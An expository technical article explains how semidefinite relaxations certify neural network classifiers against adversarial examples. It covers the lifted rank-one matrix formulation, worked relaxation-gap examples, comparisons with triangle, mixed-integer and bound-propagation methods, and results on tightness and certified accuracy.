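# Rank-one constraints and the relaxation gap in semidefinite verification of neural networks

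## How a network becomes a matrix problem with a rank-one condition

Neural network verification means proving that a trained network behaves as intended on every input in a given set, not just those tested. Most of the research concerns image classifiers and adversarial examples, which are images altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough for the network to misclassify them. Failing to find such images proves little, because a better search may succeed. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, mention one published defence that attackers broke in five days. A proof would rule out adversarial examples among the inputs it covers.

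One way to obtain a proof is semidefinite programming, a form of optimisation in which the unknown is a matrix. Raghunathan and colleagues showed how to turn the question about the network into a question about a matrix, where the only difficult condition is that the matrix must have rank one. Without that condition, a standard solver can handle the problem, at least for small networks, but it gives only a bound on the true answer, and the bound may be too loose to prove anything.

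### The worst margin

A classifier computes a score for each class and outputs the class with the highest score. An attacker may change each coordinate of a correctly classified input x̄ by at most ε, so the allowed inputs form a box around x̄. For each wrong class, the margin is that class's score minus the true class's score, and the worst margin is the largest margin over the box. If the worst margin is negative for every wrong class, no input in the box changes the classifier's output. With ten classes, checking this requires nine separate maximisations per input.

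The networks are built from ReLU units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant (the bias), and passes the result x through z = max(x, 0), which replaces negative numbers with zero. With many units, the margin can have many separate peaks, and a search that climbs one may miss a higher one. Zhang, Papalia and colleagues (2026), in *(DNN)^2*, note that the exact problem is NP-hard, so every known algorithm takes exponential time in the worst case.

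Many verifiers therefore compute an upper bound U on the worst margin. If U is below zero, the worst margin is too, and the proof for that class is complete. If U is zero or more, the result is inconclusive, because an adversarial example may exist or the network may be robust at this input and the bound too loose to prove it. *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* (Maleki, Sadig and colleagues, 2026) calls a robust input that stays uncertified a false negative. Avoiding false negatives requires a small relaxation gap, which is U minus the true worst margin. For example, an input whose worst margin is −0.3 can be certified only if the gap is smaller than 0.3.

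### One neuron in quadratic form

The matrix construction needs the network in terms of products of variables, and max(x, 0) is not a product. But z = max(x, 0) holds exactly when

- z ≥ 0,
- z ≥ x, and
- z(z − x) = 0.

The equation allows only z = 0 or z = x, and the inequalities require z to be the larger of the two. If x is 2, then z = 0 violates z ≥ x, so z must be 2. If x is −2, then z = −2 violates z ≥ 0, so z must be 0.

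The box takes a similar form. A number x lies between l and u exactly when (x − l)(x − u) ≤ 0, since the two factors have opposite signs only in between. Multiplied out, this is x² ≤ (l + u)x − lu. This form is more complicated than l ≤ x ≤ u, but it bounds x² in terms of x, and after the next step nothing else keeps the square from growing without limit.

With these substitutions, the verification problem becomes a quadratically constrained quadratic program that maximises a linear function of the last hidden layer, subject to linear and quadratic constraints. The substitutions change only the notation, so the program has the same worst margin as the original problem and is just as hard to solve.

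A single neuron is enough to illustrate what follows. Let x range between −1 and 3, let z = max(x, 0), and maximise z − 0.75x. The objective equals −0.75x for negative x and 0.25x for positive x, so it falls from 0.75 at x = −1 to zero at x = 0, then rises to 0.75 at x = 3. The true maximum is therefore 0.75. Now suppose the margin of some wrong class is z − 0.75x − 0.8. The network is safe, with a worst margin of −0.05, but a verifier can prove this only with an upper bound on z − 0.75x below 0.8.

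### Lifting

Now collect the constant 1, the input and the activation in a vector v = (1, x, z), and form the matrix of all products of pairs of its entries, P = vvᵀ. This is the lifted matrix. In the notation of Zhang (2020), in *On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples*, its rows are

(1, x, z), (x, X, Y), (z, Y, Z),

where X stands for x², Y for xz and Z for z². The trick is to treat X, Y and Z as unknowns in their own right. The ReLU equation z² = xz then reads Z = Y. The box constraint, which for the interval from −1 to 3 is x² ≤ 2x + 3, reads X ≤ 2x + 3. The inequalities z ≥ 0 and z ≥ x were linear already, and so was the objective. Every constraint of the quadratic program has become a linear constraint on the entries of P.

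Lifting moves the non-convexity into the requirement that X, Y and Z equal the products they stand for, which is the rank-one condition. A matrix has rank one when all its rows are multiples of a single row. The first row is (1, x, z). The second row starts with x, so it must be x times the first, which gives X = x² and Y = xz. The third starts with z, so it must be z times the first, which gives Z = z². Because the top-left entry is 1, P has rank one exactly when P = vvᵀ. Before lifting, a network with 350 neurons has 350 non-convex equations, one for each ReLU. After lifting, the rank-one condition is the only non-convex constraint, as Maleki and colleagues and *Towards Optimal Branching of Linear and Semidefinite Relaxations* (2021) point out.

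Non-convex means that the average of two allowed points may not be allowed. The running example has a convenient pair, namely its two worst inputs. At x = −1 the vector v is (1, −1, 0), and at x = 3 it is (1, 3, 3). Averaging the two lifted matrices gives

(1, 1, 1.5), (1, 5, 4.5), (1.5, 4.5, 4.5).

This matrix meets every linear constraint because Z equals Y, X = 5 equals 2x + 3, and z = 1.5 is at least x = 1. But it has rank two, and no run of the network produces it. At x = 1, the square of x is 1, not 5, and the true activation is 1, not 1.5.

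Dropping the rank-one condition altogether would leave X, Y and Z too loosely constrained, so the relaxation requires the lifted matrix to be positive semidefinite, a weaker condition that every true lifted matrix satisfies. A symmetric matrix P is positive semidefinite, written P ⪰ 0, when aᵀPa ≥ 0 for every vector a. If P = vvᵀ, then aᵀPa = (a·v)² ≥ 0, so the condition excludes no true run of the network. For any fixed a, the inequality is linear in P, so the set of positive semidefinite matrices is convex. A symmetric two-by-two matrix is positive semidefinite exactly when its diagonal entries and determinant are non-negative. Applied to the corner with entries 1, x, x and X, this gives X ≥ x².

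A second description makes the link to rank one easier to see. P is positive semidefinite exactly when P = VVᵀ for some matrix V, and it has rank one when V can be a single column, the vector v. Allowing more columns replaces each of the numbers 1, x and z with an arrow in several dimensions, and the entries of P are the inner products between these arrows. Zhang observes that the rank-one condition requires all the arrows to lie along one line, while the relaxation lets them point in different directions.

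Replacing vvᵀ with a general positive semidefinite matrix is a standard technique in optimisation called Shor's relaxation. It only adds candidates, so the maximum cannot fall, and the result is a valid upper bound. Zhang calls the relaxation tight when its solution is unique and has rank one, in which case the first row of the matrix contains the worst input. This is a stronger condition than a zero gap. In the running example, the averaged matrix above scores 1.5 − 0.75 = 0.75, the same as the two true runs, so even a relaxation with no gap would have several solutions and would not count as tight.

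Raghunathan and colleagues write the ReLU equation as z(z − x) = 0, while Zhang writes it as z(z − x) ≤ 0. When the network is actually run, the two are equivalent, because z ≥ 0 and z ≥ x already make the product nonnegative. That argument no longer applies in the lifted problem, where Z ≤ Y admits matrices that Z = Y excludes.

### The standard relaxation for several layers

For a deeper network, v holds the constant 1, the input, and the activations of every hidden layer, and P again stands for all their pairwise products. P[·] denotes the entry for a given product, so P[xₖ] is in the first row and P[xₖzⱼ] is outside the first row and column. For any one layer, x denotes the incoming activations, z the outgoing activations, W the weights, and b the biases. The incoming activations have known lower and upper bounds l and u.

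| True of every run | Constraint on P |
|---|---|
| zⱼ ≥ 0 | P[zⱼ] ≥ 0 |
| zⱼ ≥ Σₖ Wⱼₖxₖ + bⱼ | P[zⱼ] ≥ Σₖ Wⱼₖ P[xₖ] + bⱼ |
| zⱼ² = Σₖ Wⱼₖxₖzⱼ + bⱼzⱼ | P[zⱼ²] = Σₖ Wⱼₖ P[xₖzⱼ] + bⱼ P[zⱼ] |
| xₖ² ≤ (lₖ + uₖ)xₖ − lₖuₖ | P[xₖ²] ≤ (lₖ + uₖ) P[xₖ] − lₖuₖ |

The standard SDP relaxation imposes these constraints for every layer, together with P[1] = 1 and P ⪰ 0, and maximises the margin, which is linear in the first-row entries of P for the last hidden layer. The length of v determines the size of P. One of the networks that Raghunathan and colleagues tested in 2018 had 784 inputs and hidden layers of 200, 100 and 50 units, so P has 1,135 rows and about 645,000 distinct entries. The linear constraints do not include products of two different neurons in the same layer, so only the condition P ⪰ 0 links those products to the other entries of P.

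For the first layer, l and u are the sides of the input box. For later layers someone has to supply them, and the simplest source is interval arithmetic. To find the smallest value a weighted sum can take, use the lower bound of each incoming value where its weight is positive and the upper bound where its weight is negative, then add the bias. For the largest value do the reverse. Replace any negative result by zero, because the ReLU does so, and go on to the next layer. (Raghunathan and colleagues print the recursion without the replacement by zero. Taken literally, that would give a neuron that never switches on a negative upper bound, which its actual value of zero violates.)

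Interval arithmetic is exact for the weighted sums in the first layer, where the inputs vary independently, but loses accuracy after that. Suppose two inputs x₁ and x₂ lie between −1 and 1, with z₁ = max(x₁ + x₂, 0) and z₂ = max(x₁ − x₂, 0). Both weighted sums lie between −2 and 2, so both activations lie between 0 and 2, and interval arithmetic gives 4 as the upper bound on z₁ + z₂. The true maximum is 2. The activations cannot both be 2, since z₁ = 2 requires x₂ = 1 and z₂ = 2 requires x₂ = −1, but interval arithmetic misses this conflict because it bounds each activation separately.

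Studies disagree on how much these intermediate bounds matter. The relaxation is well defined without them, because limits on the input already imply some limit on every value computed from it. In 2018 Raghunathan and colleagues found that leaving them out left more than 90% of test points uncertified. But Ueda, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025), in *Interior-Point Vanishing Problem in Semidefinite Relaxations for Neural Network Verification*, report that removing the bounds reduced accuracy only slightly and made deep problems much easier to solve. With the original formulation, their solver succeeded on 14% of problems for ten-layer networks and on none for twelve-layer networks. Without the intermediate bounds, it succeeded on all of them at both depths.

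They explain that interior-point methods, the usual solvers, rely on the existence of a feasible matrix P with aᵀPa strictly positive for every non-zero a. If a neuron's upper bound is zero, the constraint in the last line of the table forces the diagonal entry for its square to be zero, so no such matrix exists.

Differences between the networks tested may explain the disagreement. Ueda and colleagues used networks with only 20 neurons per layer, and their accuracy comparison covers only problems that every method could solve, which in practice means networks of about eight layers or fewer. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) still describes tight intermediate bounds as critical for semidefinite relaxations of deep networks, but it bases this on earlier papers, not a new test. For wide networks, the older finding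 seems safer to rely on.

### Other ways to answer the same question

Semidefinite relaxation competes with several other methods and borrows from them. Ehlers (2017) introduced one of these, the triangle relaxation, in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*. The triangle relaxation needs no matrix. If x lies between l < 0 and u > 0, it keeps the lower bounds z ≥ 0 and z ≥ x and adds the upper bound z ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l), given by the chord that joins the two ends of the ReLU graph. The three bounds enclose a triangle. If x never changes sign within its bounds, the neuron is stable and linear, so it needs no relaxation. In the running example, the upper bound is z ≤ 0.75(x + 1). The chord is parallel to the objective, so the triangle relaxation returns exactly 0.75.

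For a whole network, the triangle relaxation is a linear program that is quick to solve, but it treats each neuron separately. In the example with z₁ and z₂ above, once the inputs are fixed, it allows every combination of a permitted z₁ with a permitted z₂, whereas the condition P ⪰ 0 rules some combinations out. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) used more than 22 CPU-years to solve the best relaxation of this neuron-by-neuron kind and found it not much better than the faster approximations in use at the time. Zhang and colleagues still cited an inherent barrier for linear relaxations in 2026 when arguing for semidefinite ones.

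Mixed-integer programming gives the exact answer. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) gives each unstable neuron a variable a that is either 0 or 1, and requires z ≥ 0, z ≥ x, z ≤ ua and z ≤ x − l(1 − a). Setting a = 1 forces z = x, and a = 0 forces z = 0. If a can take any value between 0 and 1, eliminating it gives the triangle relaxation again. For one classifier of handwritten digits, with ε = 0.1, Tjeng and colleagues found an adversarial example for 4.38% of the test images and proved all the others robust, the first exact figure of its kind. Zhang and colleagues now use mixed-integer solutions as the ground truth for small networks, but regard the method as intractable for larger ones.

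Bound propagation starts from the same three lines as the triangle but doesn't need a general-purpose solver. Chiu and colleagues describe it as a recursion over layers. Suppose we already have a procedure that bounds any linear function of the previous layer's activations. We first use it to find an interval for each x in the current layer. We then replace each ReLU with a linear function of x. To bound a sum from above, we use the chord for a neuron with a positive coefficient and a lower line z ≥ αx for one with a negative coefficient, where α may be any number between 0 and 1. The expression is now linear in x, and therefore in the previous layer's activations, so the existing procedure can bound it. The recursion ends at the input box, where a formula gives the bound. The α-CROWN method then tunes the values of α to reduce the upper bound. Chiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SDP-CROWN*,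 describe linear bound propagation as the dominant approach to verification, and it handles networks with millions of neurons. It also gives the semidefinite relaxation better intermediate bounds than interval arithmetic does, and Ueda and colleagues use α-CROWN for this purpose.

Branch and bound turns any of these incomplete methods into a complete one. When a bound is inconclusive, the verifier splits the problem into two cases, typically x ≤ 0 and x ≥ 0 for one unstable neuron, and computes a bound for each. The larger of the two is a valid bound for the whole problem. The verifier then splits any case whose bound is still not below zero. In the running example, one split is enough because the neuron is linear on each side of zero. With k unstable neurons there can be 2ᵏ cases, so a tighter bound in each case can avoid many splits. That bound may come from a linear program, bound propagation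 or the semidefinite relaxation.

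## Why dropping the rank-one condition loosens the bound

The rank-one condition is equivalent to two matrix inequalities, and the relaxation keeps only one of them. Let w collect the inputs and activations, so that v = (1, w), and let M be the block of P that represents the products of pairs of entries of w. P has rank one exactly when M = wwᵀ, which holds exactly when M − wwᵀ ⪰ 0 and wwᵀ − M ⪰ 0. By the Schur complement condition for block matrices, P ⪰ 0 is equivalent to the first inequality. The relaxation drops the second without replacing it. For a single variable x, with X the entry of M that represents x², the relaxation keeps X ≥ x² but drops X ≤ x².

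Relaxed squares can therefore be too large but never too small. The lost inequality, X ≤ x², cannot be added back directly because it is not convex. The pairs (x, X) = (−1, 1) and (1, 1) both satisfy it, but their midpoint (0, 1) does not. Some methods in later sections restore part of it with cuts. The trace gap, the sum of the diagonal entries of M − wwᵀ, measures the total amount by which the relaxed squares exceed the true ones. Since M − wwᵀ is positive semidefinite, its trace is zero exactly when M = wwᵀ, which is equivalent to P having rank one.

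M − wwᵀ has the form of a covariance matrix, so we can think of P as describing a random vector whose mean is in the first row and whose average products are in M. The constraints then have to hold only on average. Mixing several true runs of the network does not loosen the bound, because the margin is linear and the average of several margins cannot exceed the largest. The bound becomes loose when the individual draws are not true runs but the constraints still hold on average.

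### Solving the one-neuron example

In the running example, x lies between −1 and 3 and the objective is z − 0.75x, with a true maximum of 0.75. To find the relaxed maximum, consider the square of 2z − x, which is 4z² − 4xz + x². Its lifted version is 4Z − 4Y + X, and because Z = Y this is just X. Since M − wwᵀ is positive semidefinite, the lifted version is at least as large as the actual square, so (2z − x)² ≤ X and

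z ≤ (x + √X)/2.

If X equaled x², the right-hand side would be (x + |x|)/2, which is max(x, 0), and the relaxation would be exact. For a single neuron, the relaxation is loose only because X can be larger than x². The box constraint allows X to be as large as 2x + 3, which gives the upper curve z ≤ (x + √(2x + 3))/2.

On this curve the objective is −0.25x + 0.5√(2x + 3). Its slope is zero when √(2x + 3) = 2, so the optimum is at x = 0.5. There z = 1.25, X = 4 and Y = Z = 2.5, and the full matrix is

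(1, 0.5, 1.25), (0.5, 4, 2.5), (1.25, 2.5, 2.5).

The relaxed maximum is 1.25 − 0.375 = 0.875, so the relaxation gap is 0.125. This gap is large enough to make the safety proof fail, because the proof needs a bound below 0.8.

At x = 0.5, the true activation is 0.5 and the true square of x is 0.25, so the relaxation overstates the activation by 0.75 and the square by 3.75. The trace gap is 3.75 + 0.9375 = 4.6875. One random vector with the relaxation's averages takes two values with equal probability, roughly (x, z) = (2.44, 2.22) and (−1.44, 0.28). Neither value is possible in the real network. In the first, the activation is smaller than x. In the second, x is outside its interval and the neuron produces a positive output from a negative input. The relaxation still allows this vector because it constrains only averages, and the two errors cancel in each of them.

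### Neurons as vectors

We can do the same calculation geometrically using the factorisation P = VVᵀ, which replaces 1, x and z with vectors e, x⃗ and z⃗. Since e has length one, the value of x is the projection of x⃗ on e, and X is the squared length of x⃗. Raghunathan and colleagues used this geometric interpretation to explain what their constraints do.

The box constraint confines x⃗ to a ball centred on the axis through e. For an interval from l to u, the centre is at (l + u)/2 and the radius is (u − l)/2. In the running example, the interval is from −1 to 3, so the centre is at 1 and the radius is 2. The ball covers exactly this interval on the axis, but x⃗ can also lie off the axis.

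The ReLU equation Z = Y means that z⃗ is perpendicular to z⃗ − x⃗. The lines from z⃗ to the origin and to x⃗ therefore meet at a right angle, so z⃗ lies on the sphere whose diameter runs from the origin to x⃗. The inequalities z ≥ 0 and z ≥ x restrict z⃗ to a spherical cap, the part of the sphere on or above a plane perpendicular to e. Zhang uses Z ≤ Y instead, which also allows the points between the cap and the plane. The top of the cap is at height (x + √X)/2, which is the bound found above.

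When x⃗ lies along e, the cap shrinks to a single point. This point is x⃗ itself for positive x and the origin for negative x, so the relaxation matches the ReLU exactly. As x⃗ tilts away from e with its projection fixed, it gets longer, the sphere grows and the top of the cap rises. At the optimum of the running example, x⃗ has length 2 and projection 0.5, so it is about 76 degrees from e. Raghunathan and colleagues concluded that any constraint that keeps these vectors short will tighten the relaxation, so they bounded the activations of every layer.

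### A zero gap with solutions of higher rank

Now let x range from −1 to 1 and maximise z − x/2. The objective equals |x|/2, so the true maximum is 0.5, at both ends of the interval. In the relaxation, the box constraint becomes X ≤ 1, and the upper curve becomes the straight line z = (x + 1)/2. The relaxed objective is 0.5 everywhere on that line, so the gap is zero.

Only the two ends of the line correspond to true runs of the network. The midpoint solution has x = 0, z = 0.5, X = 1 and Y = Z = 0.5. It is the average of the lifted matrices at the two ends and has rank two. The bound is exact and any proof based on it is valid, but reading the worst input from the first row would give x = 0, where the score is zero. Zhang counts such a relaxation as not tight because interior-point methods converge to a solution of the highest available rank, so they would not return either of the rank-one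 solutions.

A small relaxation gap is enough for a proof, which doesn't require finding the worst-case input, but the relaxation must be tight if the solution is also used to recover an adversarial example.

### One neuron and many

For a single neuron, the triangle relaxation is at least as tight as the semidefinite relaxation on every interval with l < 0 < u. It gives 0.75 in the running example and 0.5 in the symmetric one. The semidefinite upper curve is (x + √((l + u)x − lu))/2, which is concave and meets the chord at both ends, so it lies on or above the chord everywhere. The curve and the chord coincide when l = −u. No convex relaxation of a single ReLU can be tighter than the triangle, because the triangle is the smallest convex set that contains the ReLU's graph.

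The order reverses when neurons share inputs. In the two-neuron example from the previous section, z₁ = max(x₁ + x₂, 0), z₂ = max(x₁ − x₂, 0), and both inputs lie between −1 and 1. The true maximum of z₁ + z₂ is 2. The chords give z₁ ≤ (x₁ + x₂ + 2)/2 and z₂ ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 2)/2, which sum to x₁ + 2. Since x₁ is at most 1, the triangle relaxation returns 3.

For the semidefinite relaxation, apply the one-neuron bound to each activation and add. The result is

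z₁ + z₂ ≤ x₁ + (‖x⃗₁ + x⃗₂‖ + ‖x⃗₁ − x⃗₂‖)/2.

The squares of the two lengths add up to 2‖x⃗₁‖² + 2‖x⃗₂‖², which is at most 4, so the lengths add up to at most 2√2. The bound is therefore 1 + √2, or about 2.41. The relaxation reaches it when x⃗₁ equals e and x⃗₂ is a unit vector perpendicular to e, which assigns x₂ the value 0 but its square the value 1. The triangle relaxation treats each neuron as though x₂ could be chosen separately for it. The semidefinite relaxation allows some of this freedom, but both neurons have to use the same vector x⃗₂, and a vector that lengthens one of the sums by too much shortens the other.

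The advantage grows with the number of neurons. Raghunathan and colleagues considered a layer with d inputs between −1 and 1 and m neurons, where every weight is randomly +1 or −1 and the objective is the sum of the activations. The triangle relaxation gives a bound of at least md/2. Each neuron's weighted sum ranges from −d to d, so its chord has height d/2 at zero. When all inputs are zero, every weighted sum is zero, and the relaxation allows all m activations to equal d/2 at once.

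The semidefinite bound is, with high probability, at most a constant times m√d + d√m. This follows from bounding the lengths of the activation vectors. Each activation vector is no longer than the vector of its weighted sum, because it lies on a sphere with that vector as diameter. The squared lengths of the weighted-sum vectors add up to at most ‖W‖²d, where ‖W‖ is the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. For random signs, ‖W‖ is of order √m + √d. The sum of the m lengths is at most √m times the square root of the sum of their squares, so it is at most a constant times √m(√m + √d)√d, which equals m√d + d√m.

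With m = d = n, the triangle bound is of order n² and the semidefinite bound is of order n^1.5. The true maximum is also of order n^1.5, since random input signs make each weighted sum about √n in size, and about half of the n neurons then produce an output of that order. The semidefinite bound is therefore too large by at most a constant factor, while the triangle bound is too large by a factor of order √n, which grows with the layer. This result covers only one layer and assumes the weights are random signs, which trained weights are not.

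A similar factor appears when the inputs lie in a ball instead of a box. *SDP-CROWN*, by Chiu and colleagues, analyses n ReLUs, each applied to one coordinate of a vector x with length at most ρ. Since max(x, 0) is (x + |x|)/2, the sum of the activations is half the sum of the inputs plus half the sum of their absolute values. Over the ball, the second term is at most √n·ρ/2. A method that treats each neuron separately encloses the ball in a box, which raises this bound to nρ/2, √n times as much. The corners of the box are √n·ρ from the centre, so the box allows larger perturbations than the ball does. The paper also proves that the semidefinite relaxation is exact when maximising any linear function of the inputs and activations over a ball centred at zero.

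Neither relaxation is better in every case. The triangle gives the tighter bound in the running example, and a network whose neurons share few inputs would resemble that example. But the triangle's chords are linear, so a verifier can add them to the semidefinite program as cuts and keep the advantages of both relaxations.

### When the relaxed solution has rank one

Zhang asked when the relaxation is tight in his strict sense. He looks for the misclassified input closest to a given x̂, rather than the worst margin over a box. Written as a maximisation, the objective is minus the distance from x̂, so a loose upper bound gives a distance that is too short.

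Zhang's theorems concern a modified version of the problem, which he calls the least-squares restriction. It requires the network's activations to lie within a distance ρ of a chosen target ẑ, instead of anywhere on the wrong side of a decision boundary. A half-space is the limit of larger and larger balls, so the restriction approaches the original problem as ρ goes to infinity and the target moves away with it. For finite ρ, Zhang places the ball inside the region of misclassification, so any solution of the restricted problem is an adversarial example, though perhaps not the closest one.

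For one neuron, Zhang's result is complete. Suppose the target ẑ is positive. If x̂ is zero or positive, the relaxation is tight for every ρ. If x̂ is negative, so that the neuron starts switched off, the relaxation is loose exactly when

ẑ²/(ẑ + |x̂|) ≤ ρ < ẑ.

For example, with ẑ = 1 and x̂ = −1, the relaxation is loose for ρ from 0.5 up to 1. At ρ = 0.75, the activation must be at least 0.25, so the closest input is x = 0.25, at a distance of 1.25. The relaxation gives a distance of about 1.15 and x = −0.125, where the real neuron would be off.

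The proof requires that, for a given x⃗, some z⃗ in its spherical cap lie within ρ of the target, the point at height ẑ on the axis through e. The vectors x⃗ for which this is possible form a region bounded by a hyperboloid, a hyperbola rotated about that axis. The relaxed problem is to find the point of this region closest to x̂, which is on the axis. If x̂ is nearby, the closest point is the tip of the hyperboloid, which is also on the axis and gives a rank-one solution. If x̂ is far enough away, a point on the side of the hyperboloid is closer, and the solution is off the axis.

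For a layer of neurons without biases, Zhang gives two sufficient conditions. The first is ρ ≥ ‖ReLU(Wx̂) − ẑ‖, which makes x̂ itself a solution at distance zero. The second requires

ρ < ẑₘᵢₙ/(2(1 + κ)) and ‖Wx̂ − ẑ‖∞ < ẑₘᵢₙ²/(2ρκ),

where ẑₘᵢₙ is the smallest entry of the target, ‖·‖∞ is the largest absolute entry of a vector, and κ = ‖W‖²·‖(WWᵀ)⁻¹‖∞ is large when the rows of W are nearly dependent. In words, the target must be precise and the starting point must not be too far from it.

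These conditions are narrower than the paper's summary, which describes the certificate as generally exact for one hidden layer under mild assumptions. The inverse of WWᵀ exists only if there are at least as many inputs as neurons. Because ρ must be less than half of ẑₘᵢₙ, every neuron must be on at every permitted output. A target with one neuron off has ẑₘᵢₙ = 0 and fails the condition. The theorems are consistent with the gap of 0.125 in the running example, since that example maximises a margin over an interval and has no target.

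### Why a second layer makes it worse

Depth loosens the relaxation even when it does not change the function. The running example shows this if we add a second neuron that computes y = max(z, 0). Since z is never negative, y always equals z, and the true maximum of y − 0.75x is still 0.75. In the relaxation, y⃗ has its own spherical cap, built on z⃗, whose height can reach (z + √Z)/2. The solution found earlier has z = 1.25 and Z = 2.5, which allows y to be about 1.42. This raises the relaxed maximum to at least 1.04 and the gap from 0.125 to at least 0.29. Adding the correct bounds of 0 and 3 on z does not remove this solution. A practical verifier would eliminate the second neuron because it is stable, but neurons in real networks pass on their excess length in the same way and are harder to remove.

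Zhang explains the effect with the same redundant network. Suppose x̂ is negative and ẑ > ρ > 0. For a fixed z⃗ of length r at an angle θ to e, the closest allowed x⃗ is at a distance r + |x̂|cos θ from the point x̂ on the axis along e. Tilting z⃗ away from e reduces |x̂|cos θ, so the relaxation is tight only if tilting also increases r enough to offset this decrease.

With one layer, z⃗ must lie in the ball of radius ρ around the target. The shortest vector in the ball is on the axis, and the boundary curves away from the origin quickly, so r grows quickly with θ. With two layers, only y⃗ must lie in that ball, and z⃗ can be anywhere its cap reaches the ball. The boundary of this larger region is the hyperbola r = (ẑ² − ρ²)/(ρ + ẑ cos θ), on which r grows slowly. For ẑ = 1 and ρ = 0.25, the one-layer relaxation is tight for every x̂ above −3, but the two-layer relaxation is tight only for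 x̂ above −0.6. At x̂ = −1, the true distance is 1.75. The one-layer relaxation gives this exactly, while the two-layer relaxation gives about 1.69.

In 2020 Zhang tested these predictions on networks trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. One network had three fully connected layers of 50 neurons and took images reduced to 7 by 7 pixels. The other was a convolutional network with two convolutional layers and a fully connected layer of 100 neurons. In a convolutional layer, neurons take input from small patches of the image and share weights. Zhang truncated each network after one or more layers and solved 1,000 instances for each setting, using one image as x̂ and the activations produced by another image as the target. He counted a solution as rank one if its largest eigenvalue was more than 1,000 times the second largest.

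For the convolutional network, the solution had rank one in 100% of instances with a single layer and in 0% with two or more. The success rate fell at very small and very large ρ, partly for numerical reasons. The single-layer result goes further than the theorem, because an image usually leaves some neurons off and its activations then fail the second condition. The result for several layers is less certain, because the convolutional problems were too large for an interior-point solver and Zhang instead used a two-column low-rank factorisation, which can get stuck at a suboptimal point. In his experience it succeeded whenever the relaxation was tight, but he had no guarantee.

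Zhang also increased ρ on a network with a single hidden layer, to approach the original problem of crossing a decision boundary. The solution had rank one for radii from 0.07 to 0.4 and above 60. Between 0.4 and 60, the relaxation was loose, and the input in the first row of the matrix missed the target ball but still changed the classification. A loose relaxation can thus be useful for finding attacks even when its bound is of little use as a proof.

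### Rank-one results since 2025

More recent theory is also limited to one layer. In *Tight Semidefinite Relaxations for Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks*, Azuma, Kim and Yamashita (2025) study DeepSDP, which Fazlyab and colleagues introduced in 2019 to compute a region that contains every possible output of a network. DeepSDP is the dual of a semidefinite relaxation like the one above, so it searches directly for the best upper bound instead of searching over matrices P. Azuma and colleagues call a relaxation tight when at least one of its solutions has rank one, which is equivalent to a zero gap. This definition is weaker than Zhang's, so the symmetric example with its many solutions would qualify.

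Their condition for a single neuron is that the midpoint of its input interval is at or above zero, where the ReLU bends. The vector picture explains this condition when the objective is the activation itself. The highest possible activation is (x + ‖x⃗‖)/2, and x⃗ lies in a ball centred on the axis. If the centre is at zero or above, the vector with the largest projection is also the longest, and it lies on the axis. If the centre is below zero, the longest vector points in the negative direction, and the vector that maximises the activation may lie off the axis. For x between −5 and 1, the relaxed maximum of z is 1.125, at x = 0.25, while the true maximum is 1. The condition does not cover objectives that also contain x. The running example has such an objective, z − 0.75x, even though the midpoint of its interval is 1. Such terms arise easily in a network, since a neuron that is always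 on outputs its weighted sum unchanged.

For a box of inputs to a whole layer, Azuma and colleagues assume a diagonal weight matrix, so each neuron has its own input and the problem splits into one-neuron problems. They also state a result for a layer whose inputs form an ellipsoid located anywhere. This appears too strong, because the interval from −5 to 1 is a one-dimensional ball and its relaxation has a gap of 0.125. The exactness result of Chiu and colleagues avoids this problem by centring the ball at zero.

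A larger matrix can close this gap. Besides 1, x and z, give it rows for x², xz and z², so that its entries stand for products of up to four variables. This is the second order of a hierarchy known as sum-of-squares relaxations, in which the standard relaxation is roughly the first. With z² = xz, one can check that

1 − z = (1 − z)² + z(1 − z)² + z²(1 − x).

If z ≥ 0 and x ≤ 1, no term on the right is negative, so z cannot exceed 1. This proof works in the second-order relaxation but not in the standard one, whose matrix P has no entries for products of three variables.

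Azuma, Kim and Yamashita (2026), in *Order-2 Tightness of Block-Sparse SOS Relaxations for One-Layer ReLU Network Verification*, prove that the order-2 relaxation has no gap for certain networks in which neurons interact. Each unstable neuron may share inputs with at most one other. The shared inputs must enter both neurons through the same weighted sum, up to a scaling factor. For any values of the shared inputs, each neuron's private inputs must be able to switch it on and off. Under these conditions the problem splits into blocks of one or two neurons, and the proof combines a separate certificate for each block.

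The two-neuron example above fails the second requirement because its neurons depend on x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, and it fails the third because neither neuron has a private input. The theorem also does not apply to an ordinary fully connected layer, because every neuron shares its inputs with all the others. Without the splitting, the second-order relaxation requires far too much computation. For the 2018 network whose lifted matrix P has 1,135 rows, the second-order matrix would have about 645,000 rows.

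### Certified accuracy in 2018 and 2025

Based on these results, the semidefinite relaxation should give tighter bounds than the triangle relaxation on trained networks, but leave a gap that grows with depth. Raghunathan and colleagues provided the first evidence in 2018, testing three networks on 1,000 MNIST test images with ε = 0.1. Two had a single hidden layer of 500 neurons, and other researchers had trained each to do well under a different certificate. One certificate used a bound on the network's gradient, and the other used linear programming. The third network was the one with three hidden layers from the previous section, trained on adversarial examples without a certificate.

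| MNIST, ε = 0.1, 2018 | Trained for gradient bound | Trained for linear programming | Trained on adversarial examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error under attack | 15% | 18% | 9% |
| Not certified by standard SDP relaxation | 20% | 20% | 18% |
| Not certified by triangle relaxation | 97% | 22% | 100% |
| Not certified by gradient bound | 35% | 93% | not applicable |

The attack was projected gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the input in the direction that increases the margin and returns it to the box when it leaves. The attack gives a lower limit on the true error, and the certificates give an upper limit. On the network with three hidden layers, the triangle relaxation certified no images, while the semidefinite relaxation left 18% uncertified. The error under attack was 9%, so at least half of those uncertified images could not have been certified by any method. The rest are either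 robust images that the relaxation failed to certify or images that a stronger attack would break. Their margins suggest some of each, because the attack left an average margin of safety of 1.2 on uncertified images and 4.5 on certified ones.

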